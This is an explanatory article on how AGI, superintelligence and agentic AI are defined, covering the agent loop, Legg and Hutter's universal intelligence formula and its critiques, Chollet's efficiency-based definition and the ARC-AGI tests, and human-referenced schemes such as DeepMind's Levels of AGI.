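# Definitions of general and capable AI, and whether agentic systems are a distinct category

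## Basic terms and how a language model becomes an agent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is competent across a wide range of tasks. Researchers and companies disagree about how wide the range must be, how competent the system must be, and whose competence it should be measured against. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI "I think we're there" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed within days (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition (Business Today, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, according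 to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Everyday talk about intelligence mixes several distinct properties. The Next Web reports that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. "Generally" refers to the range of tasks and "smarter" to the level of skill, and a system can have one without the other. The definition doesn't mention independence, although OpenAI promoted Astra partly on its ability to prepare taxes and develop video games with minimal human oversight.

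### Four properties that vary separately

Performance is how well a system does a task, usually compared with people. Generality is how wide a range of tasks it does at a given level of performance. Autonomy is the degree to which it works without human direction or approval. The ability to act is the power to change something outside the system, such as a file, a bank balance or the position of a robot's arm, rather than only giving people information.

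A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts it with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. A chatbot of that generation would attempt a poem, a recipe or a legal question, and do most of them badly. A thermostat is highly autonomous, because it switches the heating on and off for years without anyone approving its decisions, but its task is trivial.

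| System | Performance | Generality | Autonomy | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Superhuman | Arithmetic only | None | None |
| Early chatbot | Weak | Very broad | Little | Text replies only |
| Thermostat | Adequate | One trivial task | Almost complete | Switches the heating |
| Coding agent that must ask before each command | Strong | Broad | Low | Edits files, runs programs |

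Two older terms, narrow AI and superintelligence, can be defined by performance and generality. Narrow AI has little generality, however well it performs; a chess program that no human can beat is still narrow. Superintelligence has extremely high performance and generality. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Neither term requires autonomy or the ability to act, so a machine that only answered questions could be superintelligent under Bostrom's definition.

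AGI falls somewhere between the two, and the date people give for its arrival depends heavily on which property they have in mind. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas emphasizes generality, so he thinks AGI arrived with the first systems that had language, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Someone who also requires expert performance will reject that conclusion, even if they agree with him on the facts about the models.

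### The agent loop

A large language model is a program that continues a given text by predicting the next piece. On its own it can do nothing else, so it cannot open a web page, spend money or check what it has written. To make an agent, engineers put software called a harness around the model. The harness gives the model written descriptions of tools and a format for requesting them, then carries out the requests. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe a cycle in which the resulting system plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. They do not count a system without this cycle as an agent.

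Suppose an office manager types a request to get a parcel from Leeds to a client in Bristol by noon on Friday, for no more than £30.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the manager's request, some standing instructions and descriptions of two tools, one that fetches courier quotes and one that places a booking.
2. The model generates a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text naming the quote tool and filling in the two addresses and the deadline. Nothing has yet happened outside the computer.
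3. The harness recognises the format, queries the couriers and adds their replies to the prompt. One courier would arrive on Friday morning for £24, another on Friday evening for £19.
4. The model receives the whole text again, now longer, and generates a booking request for the £24 service. Because this step spends money, the harness pauses until the manager approves it.
5. The courier's system returns an error, since the collection slot has gone. The harness adds the error to the prompt, and the model generates a request for fresh quotes. A £28 service turns up, the manager approves it, and the booking goes through.
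6. The model generates an ordinary message giving the price and the collection time. The message contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

Commercial agents work in much the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, handles a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first requests a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again, and this cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user. Codex resends the accumulated conversation with every query, so the prompt keeps growing, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. Every model has a context window, which is a limit on the amount of text it can process at once. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with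 a shorter version. In this design, the harness maintains the text that serves as the agent's memory of its task.

The loop also doesn't depend on the kind of tool. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies it to robots, putting navigation and object handling in the same list of tools as messaging the user. The robot's harness allows only one tool call at a time because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict.

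Step 5 of the delivery shows how an agent differs from an ordinary automated process. A programmer could have written a fixed script that fetches quotes, picks the cheapest one that meets the deadline and books it. The script might even use a language model to read the couriers' replies, but it would have failed when the slot disappeared unless the programmer had foreseen the problem. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this kind of system a workflow, because its models and tools follow predefined code paths, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the steps. Anthropic recommends the simplest system that works, since agents cost more and their errors can compound.

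Step 4 shows why autonomy and the ability to act need separate names. If the manager switches off the approval requirement, the agent becomes more autonomous, but its model, tools and quality of work stay the same. Reid and colleagues also treat approval checkpoints as something the harness provides.

The technique behind most of these systems dates from 2022. Earlier work had already attached language models to outside resources: *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) lists WebGPT, which browsed the web for evidence, LaMDA, which used a calculator and a translator, and SayCan, which guided a robot. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, then combined such actions with written reasoning. In their notation, an agent at step *t* has a context made up of everything so far,

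c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action, and a policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of each possible next action. Their change was to enlarge the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all pieces of language. An action drawn from L is a "thought". It has no effect on the outside world and produces no observation, but it joins the context and so influences what the model does next.

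The gains were large on some tasks and absent on others. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the method beat systems trained on thousands of task instances by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated shopping site. It scored 60.9% on checking factual claims against Wikipedia, compared with 56.3% for reasoning without actions. It did slightly worse than reasoning alone on questions that required several facts, scoring 27.4% against 29.4%. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the failures on those questions. Invented facts accounted for 56% of failures when the model only reasoned and for none when it could look things up. But faulty reasoning rose from 16% of failures to 47%, often because the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

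A loop around a weak model therefore makes a weak agent. Reid and colleagues call the surrounding software necessary but not sufficient, and attribute much of the recent improvement to training in which developers reward a model for multi-step work that a computer can check. This training suits software engineering unusually well, because developers can quickly test whether code runs, but it suits law and long-range planning much less.

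### Where the words came from

The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted to build general machines and saw no need for a special word for them. By the 1990s, after repeated disappointments, most of the field had turned to separate problems such as speech recognition, and general machines had become an embarrassing subject. The researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that a person who talked about building one was seen as "a nutcase".

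"Strong AI" was one name for the larger ambition. The philosopher John Searle had used the term for the thesis that a computer program can have a mind in exactly the sense that people do. Others borrowed it to mean human-level ability, as AISafety.info notes. This blurred the question of whether a program is conscious with the question of how capable it is.

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 when discussing automated military production, but it spread only after Goertzel and Shane Legg began using it around 2002. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects like the chess computer Deep Blue and an attempt to return AI research to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative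 implying that everyone else's research was frivolous. She adds that some of that narrow work, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance the field.

Mitchell says common definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world, while robots continued to have trouble with laundry and doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Goertzel's circle had also expected AGI to be a point on the way to superintelligence, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

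Holden Karnofsky, who worked on AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI with an impact at least as large as that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition doesn't compare AI with people or require a single general system. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, counts 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, and finds that writers use "strong AI", "AGI" and "human-level AI" inconsistently and interchangeably.

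The term "agentic AI" came into use in about 2023, but *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes how researchers had built programs that sense, think and act for decades before language models. Reid and colleagues point out that chess engines and self-driving cars also run loops of this kind. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) traces the word "agentic" to the psychology of social cognition and raises the question of whether it merely renames an established field. That complaint has some merit, but putting a general-purpose model inside the loop is new, and it lets one system do tasks as different as booking a courier and repairing a program.

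People soon began using the word "agent" loosely. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) objects to its use for almost any pipeline that joins a language model to a tool or a data source. The software developer Simon Willison gathered 211 definitions from readers. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on a short one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison thought that people who build such systems had mostly converged on this meaning. But business executives often meant a replacement for an employee, and OpenAI was using the word in several incompatible ways. Under most of the more formal definitions, agency is a matter of degree.

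These terms don't settle how agentic systems relate to AGI. Agentic systems may be a separate category, with an ability to get results in the world that other measures of intelligence miss. They may be a stage on the way to AGI, as the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposes with "artificial capable intelligence", his term for the point at which AI can achieve complex goals with minimal oversight. Or "agentic" may just describe a way of using the same models that power chatbots, which act as agents only while they run in a loop with tools.

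## Intelligence as success across environments and as speed of learning

Years before anyone ran a language model in a loop with tools, Shane Legg, who helped spread the term AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the achievement of goals. The AI researcher François Chollet later defined it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A machine that has every answer stored in advance could score near the top on the first definition and near the bottom on the second.

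### Success weighted by simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected expert definitions of human intelligence and condensed their common features into one phrase: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that the agent can act on and that responds, such as a game, a maze or a market. At each step, it sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses an action. The agent learns the goal from the reward. Legg and Hutter borrowed this method from animal research because a test for arbitrary machines, like a test for rats, can't assume that the subject understands language.

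One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

The formal definition adds up an agent's success over all such environments:

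Υ(π) = Σ_{μ∈E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, represented as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. The symbol μ stands for one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

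K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity. The total, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

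Environments must be weighted because there are infinitely many of them and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose to weight them by simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

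Legg and Hutter then rank several agents by argument rather than measurement. A basic learning program that records which action tends to bring reward after each observation, and usually repeats the best one, can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments. It therefore outranks Deep Blue, the chess computer, which would get almost no reward outside chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter do not settle where humans rank, but suggest that people might not be far above some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses.

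A toy example with three environments shows how the sum behaves. Environment A rewards the agent for repeating its last action, B for alternating between two actions, and C for cycling through three. If their complexities are 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (Realistic descriptions would be far longer.) A specialist agent that always repeats its last action collects all of the reward in A and none in B or C. A generalist agent works out all three patterns but misses half of the reward while doing so.

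| Agent | Value in A | Value in B | Value in C | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

With the original weights, the specialist scores higher because A carries more than half of the total weight, so the formula doesn't always favour breadth. Deep Blue scores low partly because chess is fairly complex, but an agent that has mastered only something very simple can score well. Reversing the weights lowers the specialist's score to 0.125 and leaves the generalist's the same, although neither agent has changed.

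### The choice of reference machine

Those weights depend on the programming language as well as the environment, because the same environment may take a longer program to describe in one language than in another. The formula therefore requires choosing a language, or more exactly a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter call the chosen one the reference machine. A language with a built-in command for cycling through three actions could make C the simplest environment in the table.

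The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in Υ, though it matters little for many other purposes. A translator program lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines changes any K by at most the length of the translator. Because the weights are powers of two, a difference of *c* bits in K can multiply or divide a weight by as much as 2^c. Two bits are enough for the reversal in the table, and ten would allow a factor of about a thousand.

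In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the choice of reference machine can badly distort the measure, which Hutter had co-authored. In one proof, they construct an environment where AIXI's first action leads to "hell", where the reward is zero forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is always at its maximum. A reference machine can put almost all the weight on this environment and still count as universal, because every other environment keeps some weight. With that weighting, AIXI scores close to 0, and any agent that takes a different first action scores close to 1.

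Leike and Hutter also proved the converse. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the favoured policy and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. If AIXI's starting assumptions come from such a machine, AIXI can correctly predict as few as one in three bits of a sequence, which is worse than random guessing. They conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

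Legg and Hutter had anticipated part of this objection. They conceded that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but replied that one could require a simple machine. They expected that swapping one simple machine for another would make little difference among highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter's theorems don't refute this, because they show only that bad machines exist, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural.

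It is hard to define a natural machine. One proposal is to require short translators between the chosen machine and a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard. It's also doubtful that this requirement would exclude every bad case, because in Leike and Hutter's construction the length of one translator depends partly on the complexity of the favoured policy, and doing nothing is about as simple as a policy can be. Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that none exists.

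*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as grounds for the formula. Occam's razor is advice to an agent about which explanation to try first. Legg and Hutter use it to decide which successes count most, on the grounds that the test should reward agents for following the advice. This leaves a gap in their argument, because someone could accept the advice and still think that success in a complicated environment should count for more. Together, these objections leave Υ as a family of measures, one for each reference machine, rather than the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted.

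### A test that a computer can run

A more practical obstacle is that nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. Legg and Hutter accept this, and compare their definition with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but partial checks are still useful. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the definition strict and improve the tests. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating the measure, which they describe as computable only asymptotically.

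In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) explain why the obvious test would work badly. It would generate random environments, run the agent in each for a limited time and take a weighted average of the results. About 16 of the simplest environments would hold roughly 95% of the weight, and many simple environments are useless as test items because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. Hibbard had suggested excluding environments below some level of complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agree that this would reduce the dependence on the reference machine, but they see no clear way to set the level, and the test would no longer suit weak systems.

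Their own proposal, the anytime intelligence test, replaces K with a computable quantity, the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of the longest time the environment takes to respond within a set number of steps. This rules out environments that would keep the agent waiting for hours. The test uses only environments in which, at every point, the agent's actions can still affect its reward. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and each environment must give an agent that acts at random an average reward of 0, so that an agent cannot build up a good score just by playing fast.

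The test also adapts to the agent. It begins with the simplest environments and very short time slots, perhaps a microsecond. The next environment is more complex if the agent does well and simpler if it does badly, and the time allowed grows as the test goes on. An examiner can stop at any point and have a rough score, and a longer test gives a more accurate one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compare the test to a random collection of video games that starts with the easy ones. The test also discounts an agent's recent rewards while it is idle, so that it can't play at random until it gets lucky and then stop.

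The test came out of the anYnt project, whose web page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, gives the ultimate goal as measuring apes, humans and machines in one universal and practical way. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge two remaining weaknesses in the test. The choice of reference machine still affects which environments come up, although adapting the difficulty reduces its influence. Randomly generated environments also almost never contain other intelligent agents, which create much of the real world's complexity. For example, an AI system that books couriers has to deal with managers, companies and customers. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest deliberately placing other agents in the environments, but the examiner, rather than a neutral formula, would then decide part of what the test covers.

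### Efficiency in acquiring skill

Legg and Hutter give full credit for success however the agent achieves it. They consider a gigantic lookup table that holds an answer for every situation, and say that if it succeeds across a wide range of environments, they "simply do not care" how inefficient it is.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) takes the opposite position. It treats skill as the output of intelligence, and intelligence as the process that produces skill. A system is intelligent to the degree that it turns its priors, meaning the knowledge built into it, and its experience into skill efficiently. The measure covers a stated range of tasks and allows for generalization difficulty, which is roughly how far a task departs from what the system was prepared for. In simplified form:

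intelligence ≈ (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Because priors and experience are in the denominator, skill that comes from large amounts of training data counts for little. With unlimited priors or experience, developers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks yet almost unable to cope with anything else. Suppose two programs each solve 80 out of 100 puzzles of an unusual type, but one trained on a million puzzles of that type and the other saw three examples. They would get the same mark on an ordinary test. On Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent, because it had to work out for itself most of what the first had learned from its training data.

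The two accounts are closer than the lookup table suggests. An agent that learns slowly misses rewards, as the generalist did in the toy example, so Υ favours fast learners, which Legg and Hutter note one could call "data efficient". They also write that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence. But their formula, unlike Chollet's, does not penalise an agent for what it knows at the start.

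Legg and Hutter argue against judging intelligence by the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. This seems right, but it concerns hardware and computation, whereas Chollet's measure divides by knowledge and experience. Many people would call a pupil who grasps algebra in a week quicker than one who needs a year.

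Other critics think that efficiency captures only part of intelligence. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likes the definition but doubts that everything people mean by "intelligence" reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) gives a reason for this doubt. It defines learning efficiency differently, as the useful structure a system gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. A trained system that has stopped learning has zero current efficiency by this measure, though it clearly still has some intelligence. The paper therefore uses separate measures for what a system has acquired and how it behaves.

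A defender of Chollet could answer that his measure concerns what a system would do with a new task, so a pause in learning doesn't lower it. That answer works for a person on holiday, but less well for a machine that can no longer learn at all and still does excellent work. Language models fall somewhere between these cases. Their parameters normally stay fixed during use, but an agent's context grows with every observation, so it can still learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it.

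Chollet also gives up universality by tying any measure of intelligence to a scope of application. He recommends comparing general AI with human intelligence and giving it a similar set of basic knowledge. This avoids relying on a reference machine, since a person openly chooses the tasks, but the measure doesn't provide the common scale for people, rats and alien machines that Legg and Hutter wanted.

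### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet's definition is difficult to apply directly because there is no agreed way to measure the priors and experience of a model trained on a large part of the internet. The ARC-AGI tests began with his work in 2019. Instead of measuring priors and experience, their designers try to make every task new, so that earlier training cannot help much, and to require only abilities that nearly everybody has. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid.

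According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI approaches scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024, when the competition winner reached 55.5% under limits on computing resources. After a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3 model, the organisers released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its format is the same, but its puzzles are harder, mainly because they combine rules in more complex ways. The best 2025 competition entry scored about 24%.

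Both versions were static, meaning the solver received all the information at once and returned an answer. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that even carefully built static sets can become vulnerable to overfitting as developers expand their training data to target the benchmark. Chollet warned about this problem in his definition of intelligence. A rising score on a familiar kind of puzzle doesn't by itself show whether systems have become better at learning or have practised more.

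ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition, calls this the first major change of format since 2019 and lists new requirements, including exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the preview edition, which had three public and three private games. Each game had eight to ten levels, and every level introduced a new mechanic. The preview ranked agents by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. Each run could last eight hours, which allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, so an agent could rank well after a great deal of trial and error. The full benchmark appeared in March 2026 and puts more emphasis on efficiency, which it measures by comparing a system's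 actions with those of people.

*ARC Prize 2025* equates this action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two overlap, but an action count leaves out the computation between moves and everything the system learned in training. The test relies on novel games to control for the prior knowledge and experience in Chollet's denominator, so its quality depends on how well its designers guess what models have not seen. A system could also have a particular aptitude for small grid-based games, and its high score would then be weaker evidence of its ability to learn accounting or plumbing.

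Scores on the ARC-AGI series have risen quickly as models have improved. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described its benchmark as the only unsaturated test of general agentic intelligence. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it, depending on the harness. The AGI Society reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so on these games it learns with less trial and error than people typically need. ARC Prize cautions that saturating the test does not prove a system is AGI.

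### Whether AI that achieves goals is a separate quantity

Chollet's tests used static puzzles for six years before moving to interactive environments, whereas Legg and Hutter started with interactive ones. They criticised another researcher's test, in which an agent answers a series of problems generated by an algorithm, arguing that success in the real world requires an agent to be "more than an insightful spectator".

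Legg and Hutter don't draw the following conclusion, which is an inference from their formula. Suppose that someone proposes a category for AI that achieves goals in the world, as Suleyman does with artificial capable intelligence. The goals might include running a shop, repairing software and organising deliveries. Let S be the set of environments in which an agent can pursue them. The agent's score for the category is then

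Υ_S(π) = Σ_{μ∈S} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

which is the same sum with most of the terms left out. The formula contains no extra ingredient for agency, because everything it scores is already an agent. On this account, goal-achieving AI has a narrower range than general AI, and the two do not differ in kind.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe have already proposed restricting the sum to a class of environments to test specialised abilities. For example, if actions affect only the reward and never what the agent observes next, the test measures sequence prediction and ignores planning. They also suggest restricting tests to mazes or to board games.

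The weights are harder to defend. A shop with customers, suppliers and tax rules has a very long description, so Legg and Hutter's scheme would give it almost no weight compared with a coin game. Anyone interested in capable AI would probably weight tasks by usefulness or monetary value, which would strictly produce a different quantity. But Leike and Hutter show that a valid reference machine can put 99.9% of the weight on any computable environment, or on a chosen mixture of them. If a computer could simulate the shops, an agent's average success at running them would come within a thousandth of a valid universal intelligence score. This preserves the inference but also weakens it, since a formula that can be made to fit nearly any list of goals can't be used to decide which list deserves the name "intelligence".

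Suleyman's category also requires minimal oversight, which isn't part of the formula. The formula could account for it if the environment included a manager who deducted some reward each time the agent asked for approval. The test designer would choose the size of the deduction.

Definitions of AGI that leave out goals pose a sharper challenge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly by the ability to do most economically valuable work and emphasises task performance "rather than autonomous goal-pursuit". That contrast almost disappears in Legg and Hutter's framework, where an exam question is an environment that lasts one step. The agent reads the question, answers it and collects a reward, which the formula adds to the rewards from the shops and deliveries.

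A single total is convenient mathematically, but it can hide differences between kinds of environment. A model might average 0.9 in environments that require only an answer and 0.2 in those where an early mistake changes everything that follows. Separate sums for the two groups would show the gap. The inference therefore establishes only that a category of goal-achieving AI needs no new kind of quantity. It gives no reason to expect that a system good at answering will also be good at acting, which only results from real systems can show.

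The inference also doesn't hold on Chollet's account. Suppose a company trains a system on millions of simulated shops, and the system then runs real shops at a profit. It would score high on the restricted sum, but Chollet would classify the achievement as skill. He would want to know how the system performed in a business that its developers had never thought to simulate.

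## General intelligence measured against people

Legg and Hutter's formula can score any agent without comparing it to people. Three later schemes rate an AI system by how many people it outperforms or how many human abilities it has. The results are easier to interpret, but someone has to choose which people to compare the system with. A system that writes better software than most adults may write worse software than most programmers, because most adults can't program.

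### A grid of performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI. The group worked at Google DeepMind and included Legg. They examined nine earlier ideas of AGI, among them Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and concluded that a useful definition should follow six principles:

1. It should concern what a system can do rather than how it does it, so it shouldn't require consciousness or humanlike thinking.
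2. It should require both generality and performance.
3. It should cover cognitive tasks and also metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skills add to a system's generality, but AGI doesn't need them.
4. It should depend on potential. A system that could do a job qualifies even if the law keeps it out of the workplace.
5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score automatically.
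6. It should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

The resulting grid has performance on one side and generality on the other.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowd work done by people |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
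| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

Morris and colleagues listed no general system above the Emerging level in 2023, and still listed none in a revision of September 2025. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach at least that level on most cognitive tasks. ChatGPT was already Competent at short essays and simple code, but its overall level was Emerging because it was weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

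From the Competent level upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. For example, the comparison group for English writing is people who are literate and fluent in English. The Competent level is therefore more demanding than it sounds. A Competent AGI would have to match the median translator at translating, the median programmer at programming, and so on through most cognitive work, which no individual person can do. Morris and colleagues still consider this level the best fit for many earlier definitions of AGI, including Suleyman's artificial capable intelligence.

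The grid can't yet serve as a test because Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks or set the share of them that a system must pass, though they expect that share to be very high and below 100%. It is easier to show that a system falls short, since a critic only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that DeepMind has no established procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing.

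### Why autonomy has a separate scale

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on another scale, which describes how people and the system divide the work. At level 0, a person does everything. From level 1 to level 5, the AI is in turn a tool, a consultant that people call on when they want it, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads while people give feedback, and a fully autonomous agent.

"Levels of AGI" leaves autonomy out of its grid of performance and generality because designers and users choose how much autonomy a system has. As capability improves, levels of autonomy are "unlocked, but not determined". For example, even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people will still need cars that don't for driving lessons and tests. If autonomy counted towards AGI, an office manager who switched off the approval step for courier bookings would raise the system's level without improving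 it. Separating autonomy from capability also helps with judging risk, because the same model can be much more dangerous with one interface than with another.

The two scales are still connected. Morris and colleagues think that the higher levels of autonomy may only work well if a system asks for help at the right times and can model what its users want. They predicted that full autonomy would probably require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Coding agents can make hundreds of tool calls on one request, which suggests that some of this autonomy came earlier. The scheme can accommodate this, since it allows a system with uneven abilities more autonomy on the tasks it does best.

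Neither scale measures how long a system can work towards a goal. The autonomy scale describes who is in charge, and a system can be fully in charge of a job that takes ten seconds. On the grid, running a three-month project would be one task among many, and a benchmark could omit it. The principle about realistic tasks is a reason to include it, and Morris and colleagues suspect that open-ended, interactive tasks would be more realistic than conventional tests. The ability to act over long periods would therefore affect a system's level only if the benchmark's designers made it a substantial part of the task list.

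### Ten abilities from human intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. Its list of the abilities this covers is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which came out of more than a century of research on intelligence tests. Psychologists gave many tests to large numbers of people and used factor analysis to find groups of tests whose scores were correlated. The theory describes broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones, and most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it.

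Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each of them 10% of the total. A score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
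| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
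| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one accomplished person rather than with the best or median specialist in every field. They reject as a standard the "superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people collectively know. They also leave out bodily skills. The theory of human intelligence they adapt has sixteen broad domains, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and the machine version drops six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

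The scores involve some judgement. The definition describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so that evaluators can use the best tests available and developers can't simply train on the answers. Different evaluators may therefore give the same model different totals.

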